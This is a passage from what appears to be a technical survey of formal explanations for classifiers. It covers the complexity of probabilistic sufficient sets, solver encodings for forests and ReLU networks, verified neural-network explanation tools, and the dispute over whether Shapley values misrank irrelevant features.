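Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study classifiers given as Boolean circuits. They prove that deciding whether fixing some set of at most $k$ features keeps the prediction with probability at least $\delta$ is NP^PP-complete, for any fixed $\delta$ with $1/2 \le \delta < 1$. PP is the yes-or-no counterpart of #P, and a typical PP question is whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Problems in NP^PP can be solved by guessing a solution and checking it with a PP oracle. Here we guess the set of features, and the oracle decides whether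 enough of the inputs that match on those features keep the prediction.

The same question for exact explanations is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. By Toda's theorem, an NP^PP-complete problem is at least as hard as every problem in that hierarchy. Relaxing the requirement makes explanations shorter, but it also makes the problem harder in the worst case.

The hardness proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the first $k$ variables of a formula can be set so that more than half of the assignments to the remaining variables satisfy it. An explanation can only fix a feature at the instance's value or leave it free, so it can't choose a value for a variable directly. Wäldchen and his co-authors therefore replace each of the $k$ variables with a pair of features, which have the values 0 and 1 in the instance. Fixing the first feature of a pair represents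 setting the variable to 0, and fixing the second represents setting it to 1.

When the two features in at least one pair disagree, a coin toss decides whether to flip the new formula's output, so the formula accepts exactly half of those inputs. Only inputs on which every pair agrees can push the probability above 1/2, and they do so exactly when the chosen values satisfy the original formula for more than half of the remaining assignments. Further steps change the threshold from 1/2 to $\delta$ and ensure that using other features in the set gives no advantage.

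Sampling makes the counting easy if we don't need to resolve close cases. Testing $2\ln 3/\gamma^2$ random inputs is enough to tell a probability of at least $\delta$ from one below $\delta - \gamma$ correctly at least two thirds of the time. For $\gamma = 0.05$, that is 879 inputs, however many features there are.

Finding the set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, even with such a gap, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set within a factor of $n^{1-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha > 0$, unless P = NP. Returning all $n$ features already achieves a factor of $n$.

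This proof is a reduction from SAT. It replaces each variable of a formula with an AND of $q$ new features, then takes the OR of the result with a long AND of separate features. The instance to be explained is all ones. An AND of many random bits is almost always 0, so a variable is almost always false when its block of $q$ features is left free, and it is true when the block is fixed. If the formula is satisfiable, fixing the blocks of the variables that are true in a satisfying assignment is enough to reach probability $\delta$. If the formula is unsatisfiable, an input is accepted only when the long AND is 1, so a set of fixed features must include nearly all of the long AND's features to reach $\delta$.

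With 100 variables and $\delta = 0.95$, blocks of 11 features are enough, so a satisfiable formula has a qualifying set of at most 1,100 features. The long AND could have a million features, and an algorithm that could tell these two cases apart would solve SAT.

### Decision trees

Counting is easy for a decision tree, because we can compute the probability exactly by summing over the leaves. Arenas and colleagues show that the search is still hard. Finding a smallest set of features is NP-hard for every fixed $\delta$, which extends the earlier result for exact explanations. Finding a subset-minimal set takes polynomial time when $\delta = 1$, but when $\delta$ is part of the input, it cannot be done in polynomial time unless P = NP.

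The central step in the second proof shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given set has a proper subset with at least the same probability. Removing one feature at a time doesn't settle this, because a much smaller subset may qualify even though all the sets in between fail, as in the example with three features.

Approximation is also harder than in the exact case, where a greedy method finds an explanation within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. Kozachinskiy proved that any polynomial-time algorithm for trees must sometimes return a set about $n^{1-\alpha}$ times larger than the smallest explanation, even if the returned set's probability may fall slightly short of $\delta$. The proof assumes that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, one with a running time such as $n^{\log n}$.

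Arenas and colleagues identify two kinds of tree that avoid these results. In the first, only a bounded number of features appear both inside and outside any subtree, and both smallest and subset-minimal sets can be found in polynomial time. The second is monotonic trees, for which subset-minimal sets are easy to find. If a monotonic classifier accepts an instance, fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the probability of acceptance, and fixing one at 0 never raises it. We can therefore drop every feature whose value is 0 and run the deletion algorithm on the rest. In the conference example, this removes theory, and for $\delta = 5/8$ the algorithm then returns guidelines alone, whatever order it tries the features in. The method works for every class of monotonic models whose accepted inputs are easy to count.

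### Linear models

For linear threshold classifiers, computing the probability exactly is #P-hard, but choosing the features is easy under the uniform distribution. We can rank them as in the greedy method for exact explanations, by how far changing each one would move the weighted sum towards the other class. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that the first $k$ features give the highest probability of any set of size $k$ until the probability reaches 1.

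In one example, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the threshold is 5, and the instance is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, so the weighted sum is 6. Changing only the first, third or fourth feature would lower the sum by 5, 3 or 2 respectively, while changing only the second or fifth would raise it by 1.

| Features fixed | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 |

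The best of the other pairs, features 1 and 4, reaches only 5/8.

Since the probabilities never fall as we move down the list, a binary search with sampled probabilities can find where they cross $\delta$. It can go wrong only if one of the true probabilities is so close to $\delta$ that sampling can't tell which side it is on. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this by relaxing the problem. They pick a threshold at random between $\delta - \varepsilon$ and $\delta + \varepsilon$ and look for a smallest set for that threshold, which is unlikely to fall very close to any of the probabilities the search has to test. Up to logarithmic factors, the running time is proportional to

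$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the probability of failure.

Someone who needs a probability of at least $\delta$ can choose an interval that starts at $\delta$. The set may then be much larger than the smallest one for $\delta$, because for some linear models a tiny increase in $\delta$ multiplies the number of features needed by almost $\sqrt{n}$.

The algorithm is polynomial but slow. For 500 features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the formula for the sample size gives about 300 million random inputs for each of about nine steps, and Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that these settings already require a lot of computation. The proof also requires binary features and the uniform distribution. If a feature already has the instance's value 99% of the time, fixing it gains little even if its weight is large, so the ranking no longer works. *Probabilistic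 Linear Explanations* (2026) still describes the algorithm as the main positive result on the problem.

### Locally minimal sets, sampling and greedy search

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, settle for locally minimal sets. These take polynomial time to compute for decision trees and for deterministic, decomposable circuits. For naive Bayes classifiers, the time also grows with the size of the numbers in the model, as it does when counting a linear classifier's inputs by tracking running totals. If the search starts from an exact explanation, the result is never longer than that explanation. In their example tree with three features, the exact explanation has two features, but one of them alone preserves the prediction on 15 of the 16 matching inputs, which is enough for $\delta = 0.93$.

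In experiments with trees, naive Bayes classifiers and decision graphs, Izza and colleagues found that locally minimal sets were easy to compute and usually subset-minimal too. Their published algorithm makes a single pass over the features. The conference example shows that one pass can leave removable features, so we have to repeat the pass until it removes nothing. This takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ checks.

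For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that every locally minimal set is also subset-minimal under any product distribution. Each feature either helps the prediction whichever other features are fixed, or never helps it. A locally minimal set contains only features that help, so removing one drops the probability below $\delta$, and removing more can't raise it back.

For neural networks and other models without a fast exact count, we can estimate the probabilities by sampling. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random inputs estimate one probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A pass over 100 features makes 100 such estimates. For all of them to be this accurate at once with 95% confidence, each needs about 41,500 inputs, or 4.1 million model evaluations in total. The final set then has a probability of at least $\delta - 0.01$. It may not be exactly minimal, because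 the algorithm may keep a feature when the probability without it is slightly above $\delta$.

Greedy methods start with an empty set and add one feature at a time. All sets of the same size match the same number of inputs, so the set with the fewest counterexamples has the highest probability. The number of counterexamples is a supermodular function, meaning here that each feature removes fewer of them as the set grows. In the conference example, fixing framework alone removes six of the 11 rejected papers, but it removes only two once guidelines is fixed. Choosing the feature that removes the most at each step adds guidelines, then framework, then applications, leaving three, one and no counterexamples respectively.

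A standard theorem guarantees that $k$ greedy choices remove at least 63% as many counterexamples as the best $k$ features would. The remaining counterexamples can still be too many to reach $\delta$, so the guarantee doesn't contradict the hardness results. Louenas Bounia and Frédéric Koriche published a method based on supermodularity in 2023. According to Subercaseaux and colleagues, it finds small sets for decision trees significantly faster than Arenas and colleagues' exact search, which uses a SAT solver.

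A 2021 algorithm by Guy Blanc, Jane Lange and Li-Yang Tan succeeds with a certain probability and returns sets of features that are small relative to the average size of the smallest set over all instances. That average may be much larger than the smallest set for the instance being explained.

### From one prediction to the whole model

*Unifying Formal Explanations* treats all these problems as finding a smallest or subset-minimal set $S$ with $v(S) \ge \delta$, for a given value function $v$. For a sufficient explanation, $v(S)$ is the probability that the prediction stays the same when we fix the features in $S$. For a contrastive explanation, it is the probability that the prediction changes when we redraw the features in $S$ and fix the rest. These two value functions are local because they concern one instance. Averaging them over random instances gives global versions, which describe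 the model as a whole.

Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the global values, although it can lower the local ones. In the conference example, adding theory to guidelines raises the global value from 49/64 to 58/64, because knowing whether a paper has a deep theoretical result makes the classifier's decision easier to predict on average.

With independent features, the global value for sufficient explanations is also supermodular, so a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. For example, the feature "theory" adds 9/128 to the empty set and 18/128 to the set containing only "guidelines". The global value for contrastive explanations is submodular, so a feature adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. The local value functions have neither property, even under the uniform distribution.

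| Problem | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal sufficient set for a decision tree, independent features | Not polynomial unless P = NP | Polynomial |
| Subset-minimal set of either kind for a neural network or tree ensemble, empirical distribution | Not polynomial unless P = NP | Polynomial |
| Smallest set of either kind for a neural network or tree ensemble, empirical distribution | No bounded approximation unless P = NP, even with one row | Greedy approximation, if features are independent |

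The polynomial-time results follow because the deletion algorithm works whenever adding features can't lower the value. On a dataset, we can compute the global value for any model by comparing every pair of rows.

The greedy method finds a contrastive set whose size is within a factor of the smallest possible, and that factor is proportional to the logarithm of the number of rows in the dataset. The bound for sufficient sets has an extra term that depends on how strongly the features interact. Both bounds assume that the features are independent in the dataset, which is rarely true of real data.

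A global explanation also can't replace a local one. For $\delta = 0.9$, the smallest global sufficient set for the conference classifier consists of guidelines and theory, and its value is 58/64, or about 0.91. But for the accepted paper, fixing those two features preserves the decision with probability only 1/4.

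## Solvers that compute prime implicant explanations in practice

The deletion algorithm makes one sufficiency check per feature, and for random forests and neural networks each check is coNP-complete. People use a solver for these checks, a general-purpose program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints. The constraints describe the model, fix the chosen features at the instance's values and require a different prediction. Any solution is a counterexample, so if the solver proves that none exists, the chosen features guarantee the prediction.

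### Encoding a forest

Suppose three decision trees classify conference papers by majority vote. Tree 1 accepts a paper that follows the guidelines. Tree 2 accepts one with a deep theoretical result. Tree 3 accepts one that follows the guidelines and has both a new framework and nice applications. A paper with all of these features except a deep theoretical result, written 1, 0, 1, 1, is accepted by two votes to one.

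A counterexample needs at least two votes to reject. Audemard and colleagues encode the search for one as a SAT problem, with an extra variable $y_i$ for each tree that can be true only if tree $i$ votes to reject. Every path to an accepting leaf gives one clause:

- NOT $y_1$ OR NOT guidelines
- NOT $y_2$ OR NOT theory
- NOT $y_3$ OR NOT guidelines OR NOT framework OR NOT applications.

Three more clauses, ($y_1$ OR $y_2$), ($y_1$ OR $y_3$) and ($y_2$ OR $y_3$), require two votes to reject.

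To check whether guidelines and framework are enough, we set both to 1. The first clause makes $y_1$ false, so $y_2$ and $y_3$ must be true, which requires theory and applications to be 0. The solver returns the paper 1, 0, 1, 0, which the classifier rejects, so the two features are not enough. If we also set applications to 1, $y_1$ and $y_3$ are false, which makes the clause ($y_1$ OR $y_3$) false, so the three features force acceptance.

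When a SAT solver proves that no solution exists, it can also list the fixed features that the proof used. This proof doesn't use the feature Theory, so even if we had fixed Theory too, we could drop it without a separate check.

For larger forests, the encoding adds variables to count the votes, because listing every possible majority would take too many clauses. These variables would have counted as features in Bertossi and León's Shapley computation, but they cause no problem when the solver only checks whether a solution exists. A forest of 100 trees with 64 leaves each needs at most 6,400 path clauses plus the vote counter. According to Marques-Silva, SAT solvers routinely handle tens of millions of clauses, so it is unsurprising that explaining a forest of realistic size usually takes a fraction of a second. He adds that these explanations were faster to compute than those from heuristic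 methods.

A MaxSAT solver suits boosted trees because they add up numbers instead of votes. The solver satisfies all the mandatory clauses while maximising the total weight of the optional ones, so it can find the largest lead that any other class could gain over the predicted one when a given set of features is fixed. If that lead is negative, the set guarantees the prediction.

Audemard and colleagues use MaxSAT for another purpose, to shorten majoritary reasons. Leaving features free satisfies the optional clauses, and the solver can stop at any time and return the best set of features found so far. In their experiments, these sets were typically much shorter than the prime implicant explanations, even though majoritary reasons can contain redundant features.

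### Encoding a ReLU unit

Neural networks need constraints on real numbers. Ignatiev and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Let $t$ be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU unit, including its constant term. The encoding splits $t$ into a positive part $y$, which is the unit's output, and a negative part $s$:

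$$t = y - s, \qquad y \ge 0, \quad s \ge 0, \qquad z = 1 \Rightarrow y = 0, \qquad z = 0 \Rightarrow s = 0.$$

The variable $z$ is 0 or 1, so at least one of the two parts is always zero.

The network for $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$) accepts when $x_1 + y > 0$, with $t = x_2 + x_3 - 1$. The instance is 1, 1, 1. If we fix $x_2$ and $x_3$ at 1, then $t = 1$. Setting $z = 1$ would require $s = -1$, which violates the constraints, so $y = 1$ and the network cannot reject. If we fix only $x_2$, the solver can set $x_1$ and $x_3$ to 0. Then $y = 0$ and the network rejects, so 0, 1, 0 is a counterexample.

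Each unit has two cases, so a network with $k$ units has up to $2^k$ combinations. A solver can skip many of them by computing bounds on $t$. For example, if $t$ cannot be negative given the fixed features, only one case remains. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a SAT solver's search with arithmetic. It takes the same two cases as a logical statement: either $t \le 0$ and the output is 0, or $t \ge 0$ and the output is $t$.

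### Minimum explanations from counterexamples

To find minimum explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues use the hitting-set loop described earlier. At every step, one solver finds a smallest candidate and another checks whether it forces the prediction. The loop stops at the first candidate that does. Their method doesn't shrink the counterexamples to contrastive explanations, so each new set to hit contains every feature on which the counterexample differs from the instance.

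For the accepted conference paper, a possible run is:

| Smallest hitting set | Counterexample | New set to hit |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0, 0, 0, 0 | guidelines, framework, applications |
| guidelines | 1, 0, 0, 0 | framework, applications |
| framework | 0, 0, 1, 1 | guidelines |
| guidelines, framework | 1, 0, 1, 0 | applications |
| guidelines, applications | 1, 0, 0, 1 | framework |
| guidelines, framework, applications | none | – |

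The last set is a minimum explanation. Counterexamples that differ from the instance in fewer features shorten the run. If the first three had differed only in "guidelines", only in "framework" and only in "applications", respectively, the fourth check would have been the last. In the worst case, the number of checks is exponential.

### The first experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The table gives the average explanation size and the average time per explanation with the MILP solver.

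| Dataset | Features | Size, deletion | Time, deletion | Size, minimum | Time, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 4.6 | 0.13 s | 3.5 | 0.25 s |
| Cleve | 13 | 8.6 | 0.32 s | 7.9 | 5.1 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 0.06 s | 9.4 | 2.9 s |
| Backache | 32 | 19.3 | 0.85 s | – | not finished |

The minimum explanations were only one or two features shorter on average, which is a small return for up to 48 times the computation.

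They also trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to tell apart two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, whose images have 784 pixels. An explanation took an average of 53 seconds to compute and contained about 64% of the pixels on average. The SMT solvers found no explanation within an hour, and neither kind of solver found a minimum one.

The explanation depended on the order in which the pixels were checked. Checking from the top left corner to the bottom right removed the top of the image and kept the bottom, which is a valid explanation, but a person learns little about the digit from it. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave an arguably more natural picture.

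Solvers built for neural networks have since replaced the general-purpose ones. They were designed mainly to check robustness, that is, whether small changes to an input can change its class. Researchers soon adapted explanations to the same question.

### Staying close to the instance

A distance-restricted explanation has to hold only for inputs within a ball around the instance. With features scaled from 0 to 1 and a radius of $\varepsilon$, the usual condition is

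$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S \text{ and } |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

Allowing only small changes to the input leaves many ReLU units with one possible case, which makes the checks easier but the guarantee weaker. Suppose a model accepts when $3x_1 + x_2$ is above 2, and the instance is $(1, 1)$. Over the full range of inputs, the explanation is $x_1$. Within a radius of 0.2, the sum never falls below 3.2, so the explanation is the empty set, even though the prediction depends on the input.

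VeriX, which Min Wu and colleagues published in 2023, runs the deletion algorithm with this definition. VeriX+, which followed in 2024, tests batches of features by binary search. If a whole batch can vary without changing the prediction, the method removes it after one check. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries again.

Both methods try to examine the least influential features first. The order can matter as much as the solver. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), explanations for a small traffic-sign network averaged 737 features with the original VeriX order and 357 with the VeriX+ order.

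### Smaller networks and looser bounds

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) speeds up each sufficiency check by shrinking the network. The method merges neurons that behave alike and tracks the resulting error. For each class, the smaller network then outputs an interval that contains the original network's output. If the predicted class's interval lies entirely above the others, the set of features being checked is sufficient for the original network too.

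In their toy example with three features, fixing the last two gives the predicted class an interval of 31 to 59 and the other class 12 to 28. These intervals don't overlap, so the two features are sufficient. Fixing only the third gives 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which do overlap, so the algorithm tests the small network's counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample is genuine, the feature it tried to drop stays in the explanation. If not, the algorithm splits some merged neurons and repeats the check. In this example, splitting narrows the intervals to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, so the third feature alone is sufficient.

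Without a time limit, the method finds the same explanation as the deletion algorithm on the full network. With one, it gets further:

| Dataset | Full time, standard | Full time, with merging | Time limit | Size at limit, standard | Size at limit, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
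| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

If the deletion algorithm is stopped early, its current set is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal because some of the features not yet examined may be redundant. The heuristic method Anchors took about a second or less per image, but at most 25% of its sets were sufficient on any of the three datasets.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, remove many features at once without a binary search. Two features can each be harmless when they vary alone but change the prediction when they vary together, so separate checks can't justify removing both. FAME instead computes a linear upper bound on how far each other class $i$ can get ahead of the predicted one when the features in a set $A$ vary:

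$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij}.$$

If no bound is above zero, all the features in $A$ can be dropped. Choosing the largest such set is a knapsack problem with one limit per class, and FAME solves it greedily. In one of the paper's examples, the limits $-b_i$ for two classes are 10 and 20, and three features use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. The greedy rule picks the third feature, which uses at most 30% of either limit, and then the first. It can't add the second, because that would bring the first class's total to 12, over its limit of 10.

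The bounds are loose at first, so FAME limits how many features may vary at once, removes what it can and recomputes the bounds. On a convolutional traffic-sign network with 3,072 inputs and a radius of 0.01, FAME took 7.4 seconds on average and returned 322 features, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and returned 338. FAME's sets are sufficient but not necessarily minimal. They can still be smaller than VeriX+'s minimal sets because the two methods remove features in different orders. Confirming minimality with VeriX+ raised FAME's time to 138 seconds. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's sets were larger than VeriX+'s, with 333 features against 313.

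For a residual network on CIFAR-10, Boumazouza and colleagues treat the three colour values of each pixel as one feature. This reduces the features from 3,072 to 1,024, but the explanation can no longer identify individual colours, and a pixel stays in the explanation if any of its colours is needed. The main search took about 32 minutes per image on an A100 GPU, with a radius of only 2/255. It removed 476 pixels on average, though the figure reported for the complete procedure is 241, so between half and three quarters of each image remained. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network.

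### When the solver runs out of time

On large networks, many checks hit their time limit without an answer. The cautious response is to keep the feature being checked, which preserves the guarantee but can fill the explanation with features that nobody has shown to matter. De Palma and colleagues report an extreme case, using a network with about 230,000 ReLU units and a limit of 60 seconds per check. Explanations of MNIST images took four hours and contained 452 pixels on average, and the solver had not found a counterexample for any of those pixels.

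One proposed method puts undecided features in a separate group and lets them vary during later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Its explanations had 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 were undecided, and took 74 minutes to compute. Fixing the features in both groups still guarantees the prediction within the ball. However, a counterexample no longer proves that its feature is needed, because undecided features can change as well. In a nine-feature example from the same paper, the standard method proves that feature 8 can vary safely, while the new method finds a counterexample for it.

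Their algorithm, FaVeX, also switches between batches and single features, reuses case splits from earlier checks and looks for new counterexamples close to where the last search ended. These are average times per explanation, all with the same underlying solver:

| ReLU units | Dataset and radius | One feature at a time, as in VeriX | Binary search, as in VeriX+ | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST, 0.1 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
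| 100 | MNIST, 0.2 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| about 25,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 1,165 s | 1,027 s | 613 s |
| about 230,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 4,447 s |
| about 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 6,869 s | 8,284 s | 6,533 s |

The last three rows use the definition with undecided features. Binary search is slower than single checks on the largest network because the explanations are long, so most batches fail and have to be split. The results for that network are averages over only three images per dataset. Both convolutional networks had been trained to be easy to verify, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably be harder to explain.

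Training can also remove the search altogether. In 2025, Shahaf Bassan, Ron Eliav and Shlomit Gur proposed networks that output a sufficient set along with each prediction. Producing an explanation then takes almost no extra computation, but the method requires retraining the model, so it can't explain one already in use. Training encourages the sets to be sufficient but doesn't guarantee it, so confirming that a particular set is sufficient still takes one solver check.

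### Compiling once

In Shih and colleagues' method, the hard step is building the decision diagram. After that, a sufficiency check takes a single pass through the diagram, as it does for a decision tree. The congressional voting classifier has 16 features and a diagram of 630 nodes, so the whole deletion algorithm visits at most about 10,000 nodes.

Ignatiev and colleagues compared solvers with compilation on the congressman whose shortest explanation had nine votes. They trained four neural networks on the same data and found explanations of three to five votes. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better. The comparison doesn't show that solvers find shorter explanations than compilation does, because the models were different, and a given model has the same prime implicant explanations whichever approach is used.

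Compilation saves time only if the diagram is small and there are many predictions to explain. Bertossi and León's conversion of a network with 13 features took 1.3 hours. The solver took about 0.3 seconds per explanation on a dataset with 13 features. At that speed, it could compute some 15,000 explanations in 1.3 hours, nearly twice the number of possible inputs to their network.

A diagram's size can also depend heavily on the order in which it tests the features. Randal Bryant's standard example from 1986 is an OR of pairs, ($x_1$ AND $y_1$) OR ($x_2$ AND $y_2$) and so on. With 20 pairs, a diagram that tests each $x$ feature right next to its paired $y$ feature has 42 nodes, while one that tests all the $x$ features first has more than two million.

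## When the two kinds of explanation disagree

The accepted conference paper has one prime implicant explanation, which consists of its values for guidelines, framework and applications. The missing theoretical result isn't part of that explanation, but it has a Shapley value of −9/64, more than half the size of those for framework and applications. Both explanations are exact, so better algorithms won't remove the disagreement. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that disagreements like this one make Shapley values unfit for explaining predictions.

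### Where the score comes from

Theory can join eight coalitions of the other three features:

| Coalition that theory joins | Value before | Value after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5/16 | 1/8 | −3/16 | 1/4 |
| guidelines | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 | 1/12 |
| framework | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| applications | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| guidelines, framework | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
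| guidelines, applications | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| framework, applications | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
| guidelines, framework, applications | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The first row contributes −3/64 and the next five contribute −6/64, for a total of −9/64.

The coalition in the last row already forces acceptance, so adding theory can't change its value. The same is true for any classifier and any feature, so only coalitions that don't force the prediction contribute to a Shapley value. A prime implicant explanation, however, depends only on which coalitions force the prediction.

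### The argument from relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva's argument concerns irrelevant features, those that occur in no prime implicant explanation. It has four steps:

1. An irrelevant feature plays no part in the prediction. If a set of features forces the prediction, it still does so after we remove the irrelevant ones. By the hitting-set duality, irrelevant features don't occur in any contrastive explanation either, so changing the prediction never requires changing them.
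2. A measure of importance should therefore give a score of 0 to irrelevant features and only to those.
3. Shapley values can give irrelevant features the largest scores and relevant features a score of 0.
4. Shapley values can therefore lead people to examine the wrong features.

For the third step, they give a classifier with four features that rejects an input only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three differs from the pattern 0, 0, 1. The paper's printed truth table has one digit too many, but this rule reproduces its scores. The classifier accepts the instance 0, 0, 0, 1. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 forces acceptance, and leaving any of them free allows a rejection, so these three form the only explanation. Feature 1 is irrelevant, but its score of −0.172 is larger in absolute value than the 0.120 that each of the others receives. Its score is negative because learning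 that it is 0 doubles the chance of rejection, unless the other three features are already known.

A relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0 when its effects cancel. Another of their classifiers returns $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ otherwise. For the instance 1, 1, 1, the prime implicant explanations are {$x_1$, $x_2$} and {$x_2$, $x_3$}, so $x_1$ is relevant. Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output by 1/4 if only $x_2$ is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only $x_3$ is known. It changes nothing if neither or both are known, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.

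Huang and Marques-Silva searched all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, with all 16 instances of each:

| Disagreement | Cases | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 781,696 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 105,184 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 43,008 | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one doesn't | 5,728 | 3.96% |

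The percentages are high partly because a function counts if the problem occurs in any one of its 16 instances. The wrong ranking in the second row occurs in at most about a tenth of the roughly one million instances. In more than 1,500 instances, every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one.

They also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with 6 to 10 features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% to 59% of instances, depending on the dataset, but no relevant feature scored 0. These benchmarks, which include a parity function and a multiplexer, are artificial, so the rates may differ for models trained on real data.

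Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that an irrelevant feature can have the largest absolute score with any number of features from four up. Their classifier accepts an input only when the last feature is 1 and exactly one of the others is 0, so it rejects the instance being explained, which is all ones. With four features, this is the earlier example with acceptance and rejection swapped. With 21 features, the irrelevant last feature scores 0.048 and each relevant feature scores −0.0024. However, the 21-feature classifier is extreme, since it accepts only about one input in 100,000.

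### What a score is supposed to measure

Huang and Marques-Silva point to a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who justified Shapley values partly by saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Under Shapley's axiom, however, a player gets 0 if it never changes a coalition's value. Theory changes the value of six of the eight coalitions in the table, so its score fits the axiom. The dispute is over whether "influence" means changing an expected output or being needed to guarantee the prediction.

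*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that feature attribution and feature selection may simply be different, unrelated measures of importance. It replies that no apparent reading of the scores would keep them from misleading decision-makers, and that the critics' examples disprove the existing interpretations. (NeurIPS did not accept *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. Huang and Marques-Silva recommend reading the reviews, which are public.)

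For the conference paper, though, the score for theory can sensibly be read as a comparison with other papers. If the other features stay uniform, the score is −9/32 times the share of papers that have a deep theoretical result, so it is −9/64 when half of them do and about −0.03 when one in ten does. The prime implicant explanation is the same in both cases. Unlike that explanation, the score also reflects the fact that the paper wouldn't have needed its framework or its applications if it had had a deep result.

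The sign of a score matters as well as its size. In the example with 21 features, the last feature has the largest score, and that score is positive, which means that the feature's current value favours acceptance. A careful reader who wants to reverse the rejection would therefore leave the feature alone, even though its score is the largest. Changing it would not help, because the classifier rejects every input whose last feature is 0. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects this defence of the scores, arguing that an irrelevant feature plays no role in producing or changing the prediction. That is true of the minimal changes in contrastive explanations, but the feature still affects the prediction after other features have changed.

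Relevance is also a flawed measure of importance, because it doesn't come in degrees. In the earlier linear classifier with 1,000 features, an explanation needs the first feature and any 250 others. Every feature is therefore relevant, although the first matters far more than any other.

### Reference inputs and numerical outputs

Some disagreements depend on the value function. With baseline SHAP and an all-zero reference paper, theory scores 0 because it has the same value in both papers. If the reference differs from the accepted paper on every feature, theory scores −1/4. If the reference has all four qualities, every feature scores 0, even though three are relevant.

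*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows that baseline SHAP can also rank features wrongly. Its example model returns 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise. For the instance $(1, 1)$, only $x_1$ is relevant, but with an all-zero baseline, $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1.

Other disagreements arise because the model's output is a number. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, use a model with two binary features and an adjustable constant $\alpha \ne 0$:

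| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1 - 6\alpha$ |
| 0 | 1 | $1 + 2\alpha$ |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

For the instance (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees an output of 1, but its Shapley value is 0. The second feature is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is $\alpha$. We can make $\alpha$ as large as we like by changing the outputs for inputs whose first feature is 0.

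This disagreement disappears if we explain whether the output stays 1 rather than the output itself. The value function becomes the probability of keeping the prediction, and the scores become 1/2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The same change doesn't affect the scores for the conference paper. Its prediction is already the label 1, so the probability of keeping it is the expected output, and the score for theory is still −9/64.

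Létoffé and colleagues built this change into a version of the SHAP tool called sSHAP, which takes about as long to run as the original. They tested both tools on six small decision trees with more than two classes, which they already knew could produce misleading scores. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances, and sSHAP did so in none. The test shows that sSHAP can remove disagreements caused by the numbering of classes, but it doesn't show that sSHAP removes those that occur with two classes.

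### A value function built from sufficiency

To remove the remaining disagreements, Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function with

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ forces the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature's repaired score is the fraction of feature orderings in which the prediction becomes guaranteed when that feature joins the ones before it. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure voting power.

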